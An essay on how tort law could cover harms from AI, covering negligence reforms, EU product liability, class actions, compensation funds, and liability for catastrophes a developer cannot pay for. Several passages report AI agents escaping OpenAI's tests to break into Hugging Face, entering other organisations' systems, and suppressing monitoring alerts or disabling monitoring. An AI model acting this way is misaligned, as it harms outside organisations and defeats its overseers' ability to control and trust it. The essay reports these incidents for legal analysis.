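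California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, also under the Unfair Competition Law, and added a claim for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. If he can prove this, it would help anyone suing for negligence, because a developer that has seen earlier escapes can hardly argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

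California wants changes to OpenAI's practices, the profits from its alleged misconduct and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state could argue for a much higher count, for instance by including each misleading statement about safety. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter far more to the company than the penalties. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

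CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seemed to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. The tugboat case suggests that sharing a problem with the rest of the industry would be a weak defence to negligence. The objection to being singled out is fairer, because Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents in which agents under test entered other organisations' systems. In October, in response to a breach Anthropic disclosed, a White House task force told developers to report such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences for those that didn't, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

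The law would treat those incidents in much the same way. The organisation that an agent entered would be the natural claimant, and its case would be stronger if the agent damaged equipment or interrupted a service than if it only read files. Eastland notes that few precedents show how careful developers have to be, or how courts would divide responsibility between a developer and a customer that runs its model. The second question doesn't arise when an agent escapes from a developer's own test, because no customer is involved.

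### Ramakrishnan's two reforms

Ramakrishnan wants judges to fill some of these gaps by developing negligence law, without waiting for legislation. His first reform concerns duty. When a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot that distresses a child with sexual conversation, ordinary negligence law gives the victims no claim against the developer because their harm is only economic or emotional. A human who defrauded the customer or distressed the child in this way could be liable for an intentional wrong, but the AI is not a legal person and its developer did not intend the harm.

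Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty to cover such cases, requiring reasonable care not to release an agent that does things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan also suggests a version based on whether the model's behaviour violates clear expectations of safety.

This rule is narrower than compensating every economic loss, so it largely avoids the fear of unlimited liability. A developer whose model stopped working for a day would still owe nothing to businesses that lost sales. But judges would have to compare a model with a human wrongdoer, and that can be awkward. A salesman commits fraud if he lies, but not if he makes an honest mistake. If an AI sales agent invented a refund policy, the court would have to decide whether that was more like a lie or an honest mistake.

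The second reform would let a claimant go to a jury without further evidence of breach if a model has clearly malfunctioned. The developer could try to rebut the inference of carelessness by showing what precautions it took. Courts already allow similar inferences in some accidents, such as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

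Ramakrishnan thinks that victims of outrageous behaviour by a model could usually find evidence of carelessness anyway, but he worries about the expense. Suppose a victim has an even chance of winning $600,000, so the claim is worth $300,000 on average. If hiring experts to examine the developer's training and testing would cost $350,000, suing makes no financial sense. If the malfunction rule cut that cost to $100,000 without changing the odds, the victim could afford to sue, and the developer would have a reason to offer a settlement.

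He suggests that a court could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, behaviour that violated society's clear expectations of safety, or behaviour that contradicted what the developer specifically intended. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to meet all three definitions. The rule would help victims of deliberate misuse less, because a model that writes malware for a criminal may be doing exactly what its user asked. If juries nearly always inferred carelessness, the rule would come close to the strict liability that Ramakrishnan opposes.

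Together, the reforms would create a duty that covers Hugging Face's economic losses and make breach easier to prove. But he describes the wider duty in terms of releasing an agent, and OpenAI had not released these agents. Since he also wants negligence to cover risky internal use, courts could reasonably apply the duty to testing.

### European law

The European Union has legislated to fill some of the same gaps. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract.

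A claimant still has to prove the defect and its connection to the damage, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, a rule close to Ramakrishnan's second reform. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can also benefit from a presumption. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

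Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. A directive does not by itself give someone a claim against a private company, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely mainly on older national rules.

The family of a European who died after using a newly released chatbot would therefore have two advantages over the Raines. They would not have to argue about whether software is a product, or show that the developer was careless. But the directive has some of the same gaps as American product liability. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an exemption that may cover some models with published weights, though probably not those a company releases as part of its business. The directive also deals with products a company has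 supplied to others, so it is unlikely to cover an agent that escapes from an internal test.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on each country's ordinary law of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. The outcome could therefore depend on where the company sues. French law has no general rule against compensating purely economic loss, while German law usually requires injury to a protected interest such as health or property.

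## What happens when a harm is spread over many people or cannot be traced?

Most of the private lawsuits described so far concern a death, a break-in or some other specific loss to a particular victim. But a developer can also cause diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly or has such mixed causes that few victims can or will sue. The developer then expects to pay for little of the harm, however large the total, so liability gives it little reason to take care.

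Liability can fail to cover a harm for four reasons. A loss may be too small to sue over, as when an AI billing agent overcharges millions of people by a few dollars each. A larger loss may be impossible to trace to a particular system, as when a pensioner loses her savings to a fluent scam email. A harm may also build up from many lawful acts. If thousands of people use AI agents to file proper appeals with a small benefits office, applicants in urgent need may wait a year for a decision. Finally, the public may lose something valuable that has no market price, as when convincing fake videos make voters doubt real ones.

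### Millions of small losses

Suppose an AI agent that handles payments for shops has a flaw its developer carelessly missed, and it overcharges each of five million shoppers by $40. The total harm is $200m. The law may entitle every shopper to a refund, but a lawsuit costs $5,000, so nobody sues. Liability then gives the developer no reason to spend even $1m to prevent the error.

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. A $10m case works out to $2 per shopper instead of $5,000. The American judge Richard Posner wrote that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30." According to the legal scholar Klerman, Posner thought class actions particularly important when many people suffer small, similar injuries, because otherwise nobody would sue and nothing would deter the wrong.

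Buyers of defective windows brought one such case. Posner praised the class action in that case in 2014 as an ingenious innovation, but his court rejected the settlement, which would have paid the lawyers $11m and, by his estimate, the buyers at most $8.5m.

Class actions can work for AI harms only if a court can decide everyone's claim on largely the same evidence. FindLaw's *Pastor v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co* (2007) summarises a case in which tens of thousands of people had small claims against an insurer. The court refused to let them sue as a class because each claim needed its own hearing, and the hearings would have cost more than the claims were worth. The shoppers would probably pass this test because the same flaw overcharged all of them, but people who received different bad advice from a chatbot might not. The developer's contract may also forbid its own customers from bringing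 class actions, and American courts usually enforce such terms.

In *High Cost Little Compensation No Harm to Deter*, Johnston (2017) argues that consumer class actions are very inefficient. In the largest settlements, only a small fraction of the class receives anything, and the lawyers' fees often exceed the class's total compensation. He also objects that companies may settle cases where consumers suffered no harm.

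The low payout is a strong objection to class actions as compensation, but it matters less for deterrence, which depends on what the developer pays. If 5% of the shoppers claim their $40 and the developer keeps the rest, it pays $10m for $200m of harm. If it has to give the unclaimed money to charity, it pays the full $200m.

A state attorney general can sue without assembling a class or finding a victim. In November 2026 Oregon sued OpenAI for at least $2.035bn, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children. The state's attorney general said that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Eight other states had sued a month earlier, using a consumer-protection strategy that won $942m from Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms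 Teens* (2026).

That strategy can be used in AI cases if the state can show that the developer misled consumers or treated them unfairly. It fits the overcharged shoppers fairly well, but it would be harder to use for strangers who bought nothing from the developer and were promised nothing. Attorneys general also have limited staff, and most are elected, so they may prefer cases about children to cases about $40 overcharges.

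The penalties may also bear little relation to the harm. For example, WKMS's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026) reports that Kentucky is seeking $2,000 per count from Character Technologies. At that rate, the penalty would be $10bn, or 50 times the harm, if a court counted each overcharged shopper as a violation, but only $2,000 if it counted the flaw as a single violation.

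### Harm that no single victim can prove

Suppose that 100,000 people a year fall for a certain kind of fraud and lose $3,000 each. Developers carelessly release models that help the criminals, and the number of victims rises to 120,000. AI has therefore caused 20,000 frauds and $60m of harm. But nothing distinguishes the extra victims from the others, so the chance that AI caused any one victim's loss is one in six. A civil court normally requires proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, so all 120,000 claims fail.

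In general, if AI raises the number of victims by a proportion *r*, the chance that it caused any one loss is

r / (1 + r)

This is more than one-half only if *r* is greater than 1, that is, if AI has more than doubled the number of victims. Beyond that point every claim succeeds, including those of people whom criminals would have defrauded anyway.

| Rise in fraud due to AI | Victims | Chance that AI caused a given loss | Harm caused by AI | Damages under the usual standard | Damages in proportion to probability |
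|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120,000 | 17% | $60m | $0 | $60m |
| 100% | 200,000 | 50% | $300m | $0 | $300m |
| 150% | 250,000 | 60% | $450m | $750m | $450m |

Damages proportional to probability would make the developers pay for the harm they caused in all three cases. When the rise is 20%, each victim would receive one-sixth of $3,000, or $500.

Some American courts already award damages to patients in proportion to the chance of survival they lost. In a Massachusetts case decided in 2008, a doctor had carelessly failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer when the man had a 37.5% chance of survival. The man would probably have died even with a correct diagnosis, but the court allowed 37.5% of the full damages for his death. It limited the rule to medical malpractice, where reliable evidence about the odds is more likely to exist.

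Applying the rule to AI would require a credible estimate of how much fraud would have happened without AI. That estimate will be hard to produce if criminals everywhere adopt AI at about the same time. The victims would also need a class action, because a $500 claim is too small to justify a suit that costs $5,000 to bring.

Victims would still have to decide which developer to sue. Judith Sindell faced a similar difficulty when she sued over DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. She alleged that the drug had given her cancer, but she could not identify the company that made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court adopted market-share liability, under which each producer pays in proportion to its share of the market. The plaintiff has to sue companies that together made a substantial share of the drug. New York's highest court went further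 in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly*, letting plaintiffs collect even from companies that could prove they hadn't made the pills in question (Page, 2020, *Diethylstilbestrol and the Birth of Market-Share Liability*).

Market share was a reasonable measure of responsibility for DES because the companies sold essentially the same drug. It would be a fair measure for AI only if competing models were about equally dangerous. Suppose two developers each have half the market, but one's model writes 90% of the AI scams that cause the $60m of harm. Each developer would pay $30m, although the safer model caused only $6m of the harm. If the safer model's developer eliminated that $6m, total harm would fall to $54m and its bill to $27m, so it would save only $3m by preventing $6m of harm. A court could do better by dividing the damages according to tests of how often each model writes a scam when asked.

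Several companies may also have contributed to a single system, with one supplying the data, another training the model, a third adapting it and a fourth offering it to the public. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes dividing liability according to how far each party's intentions shaped the harmful output. A customer who removes a model's safeguards would take on a larger share, leaving the original developer with a smaller one. The proposal is based on the American law on cleaning up toxic waste sites, and each company would have to disprove the share assigned to it. That law is often harsher in practice, because it can make one polluter pay the whole cost unless the polluter proves there is a reasonable way to divide it.

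### Records that let people trace harm

Sindell could not name the manufacturer because she did not know which company made the pills her mother took. A 2013 American statute has since made drugs easier to trace. It requires manufacturers to put a unique identifier on most packages of prescription drugs and requires companies in the supply chain to keep records of where the packages go.

AI developers and their customers could keep similar records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an auditable chain from the source data, through the model's inferences and the agent's decision, to the action and its effect. Each handoff between agents has its own entry. In the case of the overcharged shoppers, such records could show which agent set the wrong price and whose model it ran on.

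This helps only if a victim has some clue that leads to the right records. Unlike a drug package, which carries the drug's identifier, a scam email doesn't identify the model that wrote it. Criminals who run a model on their own computers will keep no records for their victims. Agents must also be unable to tamper with the records. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

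Liability alone may discourage developers from keeping records, because good records make them easier to sue. Courts could counter this by presuming that a developer's system caused the harm if the developer failed to keep logs that would have settled the question. Under a similar European rule, courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence.

Records that identify the system may still not show what went wrong inside it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the example of an Uber test vehicle that killed someone in Arizona in 2018. Even a detailed investigation may not establish whether such a death resulted from poor human oversight, inadequate sensor programming or a wider flaw in the system. This uncertainty matters more under negligence than under strict liability.

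### Harms with no wrongdoer or no price

An ordinary lawsuit needs a defendant who did something wrong. Perfect records would not identify one for the queue at the benefits office, because they would show only that thousands of people had filed lawful appeals. Other harms of this kind include the environmental damage from computing and the gradual erosion of reliable information, both of which *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) lists among the long-term effects of AI.

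Public nuisance better fits such harms because it concerns damage to a whole community. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors when they knew it was dangerous. The cities and counties that sued did not have to prove whose paint was on each wall, and the companies later agreed to pay $305m. Other courts have been less willing to extend the doctrine. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465m opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product.

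To apply the lead paint precedent to AI, a state would need to show that a developer knowingly helped create a public danger and that a court could order something to reduce it. California's nuisance claim over the Hugging Face attack has a reasonable chance of meeting the second requirement, since a judge could order OpenAI to make its testing safer. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the danger careless tests pose to companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users outweighs their benefit to society.

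Florida, which also alleges public nuisance, claims that even ordinary use of ChatGPT weakens people's critical thinking, according to The New Indian Express' *'Utter disregard for the risk to human life'*. If that were true, a court could order warnings or design changes, but there would be nothing to remove, as there is with lead paint. The benefits office would have an even weaker claim against a developer whose agents had only helped people exercise their rights.

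Courts can sometimes value a loss that has no market price. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, economists asked Americans what their households would pay to prevent another spill like it, and estimated the total at about $2.8bn. Governments could claim for the damage because they held the coast and wildlife in trust for the public. A similar claim for lost public confidence in elections would need a law saying who could bring it, and a reliable way to measure how much confidence a particular developer had destroyed. Neither exists, and the measurement may never be reliable enough.

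### Compensation without fault

A compensation fund can pay victims without deciding whether anyone was careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, examines how such funds might cover harm done by AI agents. A victim would need to show only that the harm happened and was of a kind the fund covered, such as an unauthorised payment. Victims could collect sooner, and developers could predict their costs more easily.

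The best-known model is America's National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which has paid more than $4bn since the 1980s. If a patient suffers a listed injury within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. This avoids the problem that defeated the fraud victims, who could not prove that AI caused their individual losses. A fund for them could pay all 120,000 victims in full for $360m, or $500 each for $60m.

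Deterrence weakens because the payments no longer depend on how careful each company was. Manufacturers fund the vaccine programme through a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against, and the rate is the same however safe the product is. If AI developers paid a similar flat levy, none could lower its bill much by making its model safer. Haykel warns that companies may then invest too little in safety. A levy that rose with a model's measured risk would restore some of the incentive, but nobody yet has good enough data to set one accurately.

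Participation would also have to be compulsory, or the safest developers might leave to avoid subsidising the others. Haykel suggests collecting reports of AI incidents and starting with a narrow pilot, such as one covering unauthorised transactions above a minimum size made by financial agents. That minimum could exclude the shoppers who lost $40, although a fund with access to the payment records could refund them automatically at little cost.

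He also considers funds that leave liability in place. The American oil spill fund pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, and then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund would work well for the shoppers, who would be paid quickly while the developer would still bear the cost. It would do little to deter the fraud, because the fund, like the victims, would not know whom to pursue.

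Tran mainly objects to governments financing such funds. Vaccines protect the public, so the public has a reason to share their risks, but private companies develop AI largely for profit. If taxpayers covered the damage, the companies would keep the gains and have less reason to prevent losses. This objection is much weaker against a fund that the developers finance.

### Victims in other countries

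Suppose the five million overcharged shoppers are spread evenly across 50 countries. Each country then has 100,000 victims with combined losses of $4m. Many countries have nothing like an American class action, and even where one is possible, a suit that would easily be worth bringing for $200m may not be worth bringing for $4m.

Even a claim for one large loss can be hard to pursue abroad. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised questions about which country's courts should hear it and whose law should apply. Countries also differ in how much compensation they allow and how well their courts work. A developer with no assets in the victim's country may be able to ignore a judgment unless a court in its own country enforces it. A government has more resources to sue abroad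 than most victims do, and British Columbia is already suing OpenAI.

Tran cites the no-fault programmes that international bodies set up for COVID-19 vaccines as a way to compensate people without access to good courts. These programmes offered compensation even in conflict zones and countries with weak legal systems. An AI fund could do the same if developers or governments agreed to finance it.

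Treaties on nuclear accidents make the operator of a power station liable to foreign victims without proof of fault, so victims don't have to work out which supplier or contractor was to blame. The treaties also send all the claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened.

The treaties work this way because a power station has one obvious operator. In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open American model, and the chatbot gives patients inaccurate health information. If a treaty made the local company solely liable, the company might be unable to pay. If the treaty made the American developer solely liable, it would have to answer for changes it did not make and could not see. Tran considers it nearly impossible in practice to choose between them.

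Countries would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and how long victims have to claim. The Paris Convention on nuclear liability generally allows ten years for property damage, and a later protocol allows thirty for personal injury, but a slow decline in public trust has no clear starting date. Nuclear states never all joined one liability system. Europe's two main treaties operated separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in a country that had signed one did not automatically create liability for damage in a country that had signed the other. China remained outside both. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement on AI even harder.

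## What if the harm is larger than the developer can pay?

Either strict liability or negligence would lead the developer in the invented example to buy the $1bn safeguard if it could pay for the $500bn disaster. But it has only $50bn, so an award above that amount cannot make it any more careful.

### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls people "judgment proof" if they cannot fully pay the damages they owe. He modelled people whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause, and found that strict liability leads them to take too little care. They weigh the cost of a precaution against the chance of losing what they own, and ignore any harm beyond that.

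| Strict liability, $50bn of assets | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $4bn | $4bn |
| Cost of safeguard | $0 | $1bn |
| Expected damages the developer pays | $0.5bn | $0.1bn |
| Developer's net result | +$3.5bn | +$2.9bn |
| Expected harm left with victims | $4.5bn | $0.9bn |
| Society's net result | −$1bn | +$2bn |

The safeguard cuts the chance of disaster by 0.8 percentage points, which saves the developer 0.8% of $50bn, or $0.4bn. Since the safeguard costs $1bn, the developer deploys without it. The developer would need $125bn of assets for the safeguard to pay for itself, because 0.8% of $125bn is $1bn.

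A developer needs even more wealth for a less effective precaution to be worth adopting. One that costs $0.3bn and cuts the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points would reduce expected harm by $0.5bn, but only a developer with more than $300bn in assets would gain by adopting it. Limited assets also distort the decision to deploy. If the deployment earned only $1.5bn, a developer that could pay for the full harm would cancel it. A developer with $50bn in assets would go ahead without the safeguard and expect to make $1bn, while society's expected net loss would be $3.5bn.

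Negligence does slightly better here. A developer that buys the safeguard escapes liability, so it saves the whole $0.5bn of expected damages instead of $0.4bn. It would therefore buy the safeguard if it had more than $100bn. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) also finds that the two rules give different incentives when the defendant cannot pay in full. But $100bn is still twice what this developer has, and negligence works only for precautions that a court can judge.

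### How much the owners stand to lose

Companies can choose to have less at risk. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose their investment, but they generally don't have to pay the company's debts. This encourages investment, but it also protects a parent company that puts its most dangerous work into a subsidiary. If the developer deployed through a subsidiary with $1bn of assets, the safeguard would reduce expected damages by only $8m. Victims could still sue the parent for its own carelessness, but courts rarely make a parent pay just because it owns the subsidiary. In 1990 the economists Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that efforts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% since 1967. Trout counts their study as strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem.

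However, owners can lose more than a court can seize. Trout discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which owners also lose their company's future profits if it becomes insolvent. If those profits were worth $80bn today, the owners in the example would have $130bn at stake, enough to make the safeguard worthwhile. But a start-up that expects to fail unless it beats its rivals to market has little reason to protect profits it may never earn. In the model, such a company takes even less care than its lack of assets would suggest.

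Trout asked whether developers could survive a $20bn judgment, roughly the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while several start-ups probably could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300bn, because it was losing billions of dollars a year and might not be able to raise more after a disaster. Those figures date from 2025. Even a much higher valuation would not guarantee payment, because much of it would reflect hopes about the future and could disappear within days of a catastrophe.

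Trout concludes that other problems, such as the race for market share, matter more than developers' inability to pay for the harm they cause. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold even $80bn in cash. This view is plausible for a $20bn accident, but much larger accidents are possible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16tn. No developer could pay for an engineered pandemic on that scale.

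Owners may also expect the government to rescue them. Trout notes that governments cannot credibly promise to let an industry fail if they consider it vital to the economy or national security. If the owners in the example expected a 50% chance of a rescue that let them keep their $50bn, the safeguard would save them only $0.2bn. Governments can also help less visibly, by cleaning up the damage, supporting victims or giving the company contracts. But Trout found little such help after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, and notes that public anger after an AI disaster could lead to tougher regulation instead of a bailout.

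If a disaster killed everyone, nobody could sue, so the developer's wealth would make no difference. The owners would still want to avoid their own deaths, but liability would give them no further reason to prevent everyone else's.

### Punitive damages for near misses

If a disaster would cause more harm than a developer can pay for, courts have to charge the developer for the risk before the disaster happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. When a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would therefore add punitive damages for the risk the developer took, even if nobody at the company was malicious or reckless.

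In its simplest form, the calculation is

award = uncollectable expected harm ÷ probability of a near miss

In the example, victims of the $500bn disaster could collect only $50bn, leaving $450bn uncompensated. Without the safeguard, the chance of disaster is 1%, so the expected uncompensated harm is $4.5bn. If the same deployment has a 20% chance of producing a near miss, the award for a near miss is $22.5bn, a twentieth of $450bn, because a near miss is 20 times as likely as the disaster. The developer then pays $4.5bn on average for near misses, which equals the expected liability it would otherwise escape.

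The next table compares the original safeguard with a patch that costs the same but prevents only near misses. It keeps the award at $22.5bn and leaves out the small harm that near misses cause.

| | No safeguard | Safeguard | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a near miss | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Cost of precaution | $0 | $1bn | $1bn |
| Expected punitive damages | $4.5bn | $0.9bn | $0.9bn |
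| Expected damages after a disaster | $0.5bn | $0.1bn | $0.5bn |
| Developer's net result | −$1bn | +$2bn | +$1.6bn |
| Society's net result | −$1bn | +$2bn | −$2bn |

The safeguard cuts the chances of a near miss and a catastrophe by four-fifths each, so the developer's incentives match society's exactly. With the patch, the developer makes $1.6bn while society loses $2bn. A developer might produce this result by blocking the small break-ins that attract attention while leaving the model just as capable of a large one. A safeguard that prevents catastrophes but not near misses creates the opposite problem, because it saves the developer only the original $0.4bn. A fixed award therefore gives exactly the right incentive only when a safeguard cuts near misses and catastrophes in the same proportion.

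A court could try to recalculate the award for the precautions the developer actually took. With the patch, the uncollectable expected harm is still $4.5bn but the chance of a near miss is only 4%, so the award rises to $112.5bn. The developer has only $50bn. Even if each near miss cost it all of that, it would make $0.5bn on average by deploying with the patch.

Weil acknowledges that his plan could lead companies to eliminate warning shots without doing much about catastrophic risk. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and would make the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks move together. This correction is right in theory, but to apply it a court would have to estimate how a safeguard changes the chance of something that has never happened.

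The award also has to be small enough to collect. With $4.5bn of uncollectable expected harm, a developer with $50bn can pay the award only if the chance of a near miss is at least 9%. At $10m a life, the extinction of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000tn, so a one in a million chance of it would represent $80bn of expected harm. With a 20% chance of a near miss, the award would be $400bn.

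Awards this large would give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. Someone also has to sue, and no one has a claim if a near miss hurts nobody. Weil's plan might cover events like the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had not sued by the end of September 2026.

### Hanson's formula and the constitutional limits

The economist Robin Hanson proposed something similar in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes all human control. Hanson thought this unlikely, but suggested strict liability for AI accidents that resemble its early stages, with

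damages = (M + H) × F^N

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a minimum amount that applies even to trivial harm, and *F* is a multiplier greater than 1. *N* is how many of eight warning signs helped cause the harm. The signs include self-improvement, deliberate deception, theft and resistance to the owners' control. If *M* is $10m, *H* is $5m and *F* is 3, the developer would owe about $1.2bn if four signs contributed and about $98bn if all eight did.

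Counting warning signs is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but damages based on the count have no definite relation to the risk. Removing any one sign cuts the damages by two-thirds, whether or not that sign was the most dangerous, so a developer would remove whichever was cheapest.

Current American law would probably not permit either kind of award. Weil complains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the law greatly limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards significantly above nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. For a near miss that did $10m of damage, nine times the damage would be $90m. An award of $22.5bn would be 2,250 times the damage. For that award to be only nine times the damage, the near miss would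 have to do $2.5bn of damage.

A 1993 case gives Weil some support. The Court upheld punitive damages of $10m on actual damages of only $19,000, and several justices considered how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But in a 2007 case against Philip Morris, the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it. A legislature could instead create a civil penalty for near misses, which would also remove the need to find a plaintiff. But the Constitution also forbids excessive fines, so a penalty of $22.5bn for $10m of damage would still invite a challenge.

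### Making rivals share the bill

Under Friedman's proposal of shared residual liability, if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers would together have to cover the rest. American insurers already do something similar through state guaranty associations, which pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

A formula would set each company's share according to how risky the company is, and might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose the developer in the example has four rivals, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. After the $500bn disaster, the developer would lose its $50bn, and the rivals would owe $180bn, $135bn, $90bn and $45bn, if they had that much.

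The rivals would then want the developer to buy the safeguard, because it would cut their combined expected bill from $4.5bn to $0.9bn. Buying it would leave the developer $0.6bn worse off, so if the rivals paid the developer between $0.6bn and $3.6bn to buy it, everyone would gain. Coase described this kind of bargain, which is much more practical among five companies that understand the technology than among 100 million strangers.

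Friedman expects the companies to find their own ways to reduce the shared risk, such as audits or agreed safety practices. They might also insure one another and charge careless members more. He thinks they would share safety research more readily. At present, a developer that invents a better way to control AI systems has trouble profiting from it, because rivals can copy it. Under his plan, the developer would benefit from the copying, because its rivals' disasters would cost it money. He also thinks companies could respond faster than regulators, who know less about the technology.

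Each rival would prefer another to pay for the safeguard. The safeguard would save the smallest rival only $0.36bn, so that rival would not pay the developer $0.6bn by itself. Each of the other three would save more than $0.6bn, but might still wait for another to pay. A developer might also delay a safeguard it would have bought anyway, hoping that its rivals would pay for it.

Trout finds evidence of this weakness in the nuclear industry. Since 1975, American law has required nuclear operators to help pay for a serious accident at any operator's plant, with payment due afterward. Yet operators did not create an effective body to police one another until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they also began paying some premiums in advance. Shared liability for future accidents may therefore do little to make companies police one another until a disaster makes the costs seem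 real.

Agreements among rivals can also harm customers. If five developers may discuss which models are safe enough to release, they could also agree to delay releases to keep prices high, or to demand precautions that a newcomer could not afford. Friedman thinks that genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A wider exemption would make it harder to stop companies from using safety as an excuse for collusion.

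Careful companies would also pay for reckless ones. Friedman's formula reduces this problem by charging riskier companies more, but the computing power and revenue it uses mostly measure a company's size. A big developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe no less unless the formula also measured its precautions. If the shares were large enough, one company's disaster could bankrupt several others that had done nothing wrong.

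The plan could weaken the responsible company's incentives if its rivals started paying too soon. Friedman's main answer is to make them pay only after that company has exhausted its assets. The developer in the example would then still save $0.4bn by buying the safeguard, so its direct incentive would be unchanged. Any improvement would have to come from its rivals or from the prospect of paying a smaller share when they caused disasters.

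Friedman would still consider an earlier trigger for the rivals' payments. A company close to a breakthrough in safety might be worth saving, and its collapse could send its staff and technology to a less scrupulous competitor. But if the rivals started paying after the first $20bn, the safeguard would save the developer only $0.16bn. To preserve more of the developer's incentive to adopt it, Friedman would treat the rivals' payments as loans that the company must repay.

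### Money posted before deployment

A government could instead prohibit a company from deploying unless it holds a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a requirement can improve decisions about how much care to take and whether to engage in an activity, but can also shut out companies whose activities are worthwhile. In the example, a minimum of $125bn would make the safeguard worth its cost to the developer. It would also exclude the developer with $50bn, even though deploying with the safeguard would benefit society by $2bn.

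A company can meet the minimum asset requirement and then spend or move the assets, so requiring it to deposit money with an independent custodian is safer. The deposit is expensive even if nothing goes wrong. If the custodian kept $125bn in safe bonds for a year, and the developer could have earned three percentage points more by investing the money itself, the deposit would cost the developer $3.75bn. That is more than the $3bn it would make from deploying with the safeguard.

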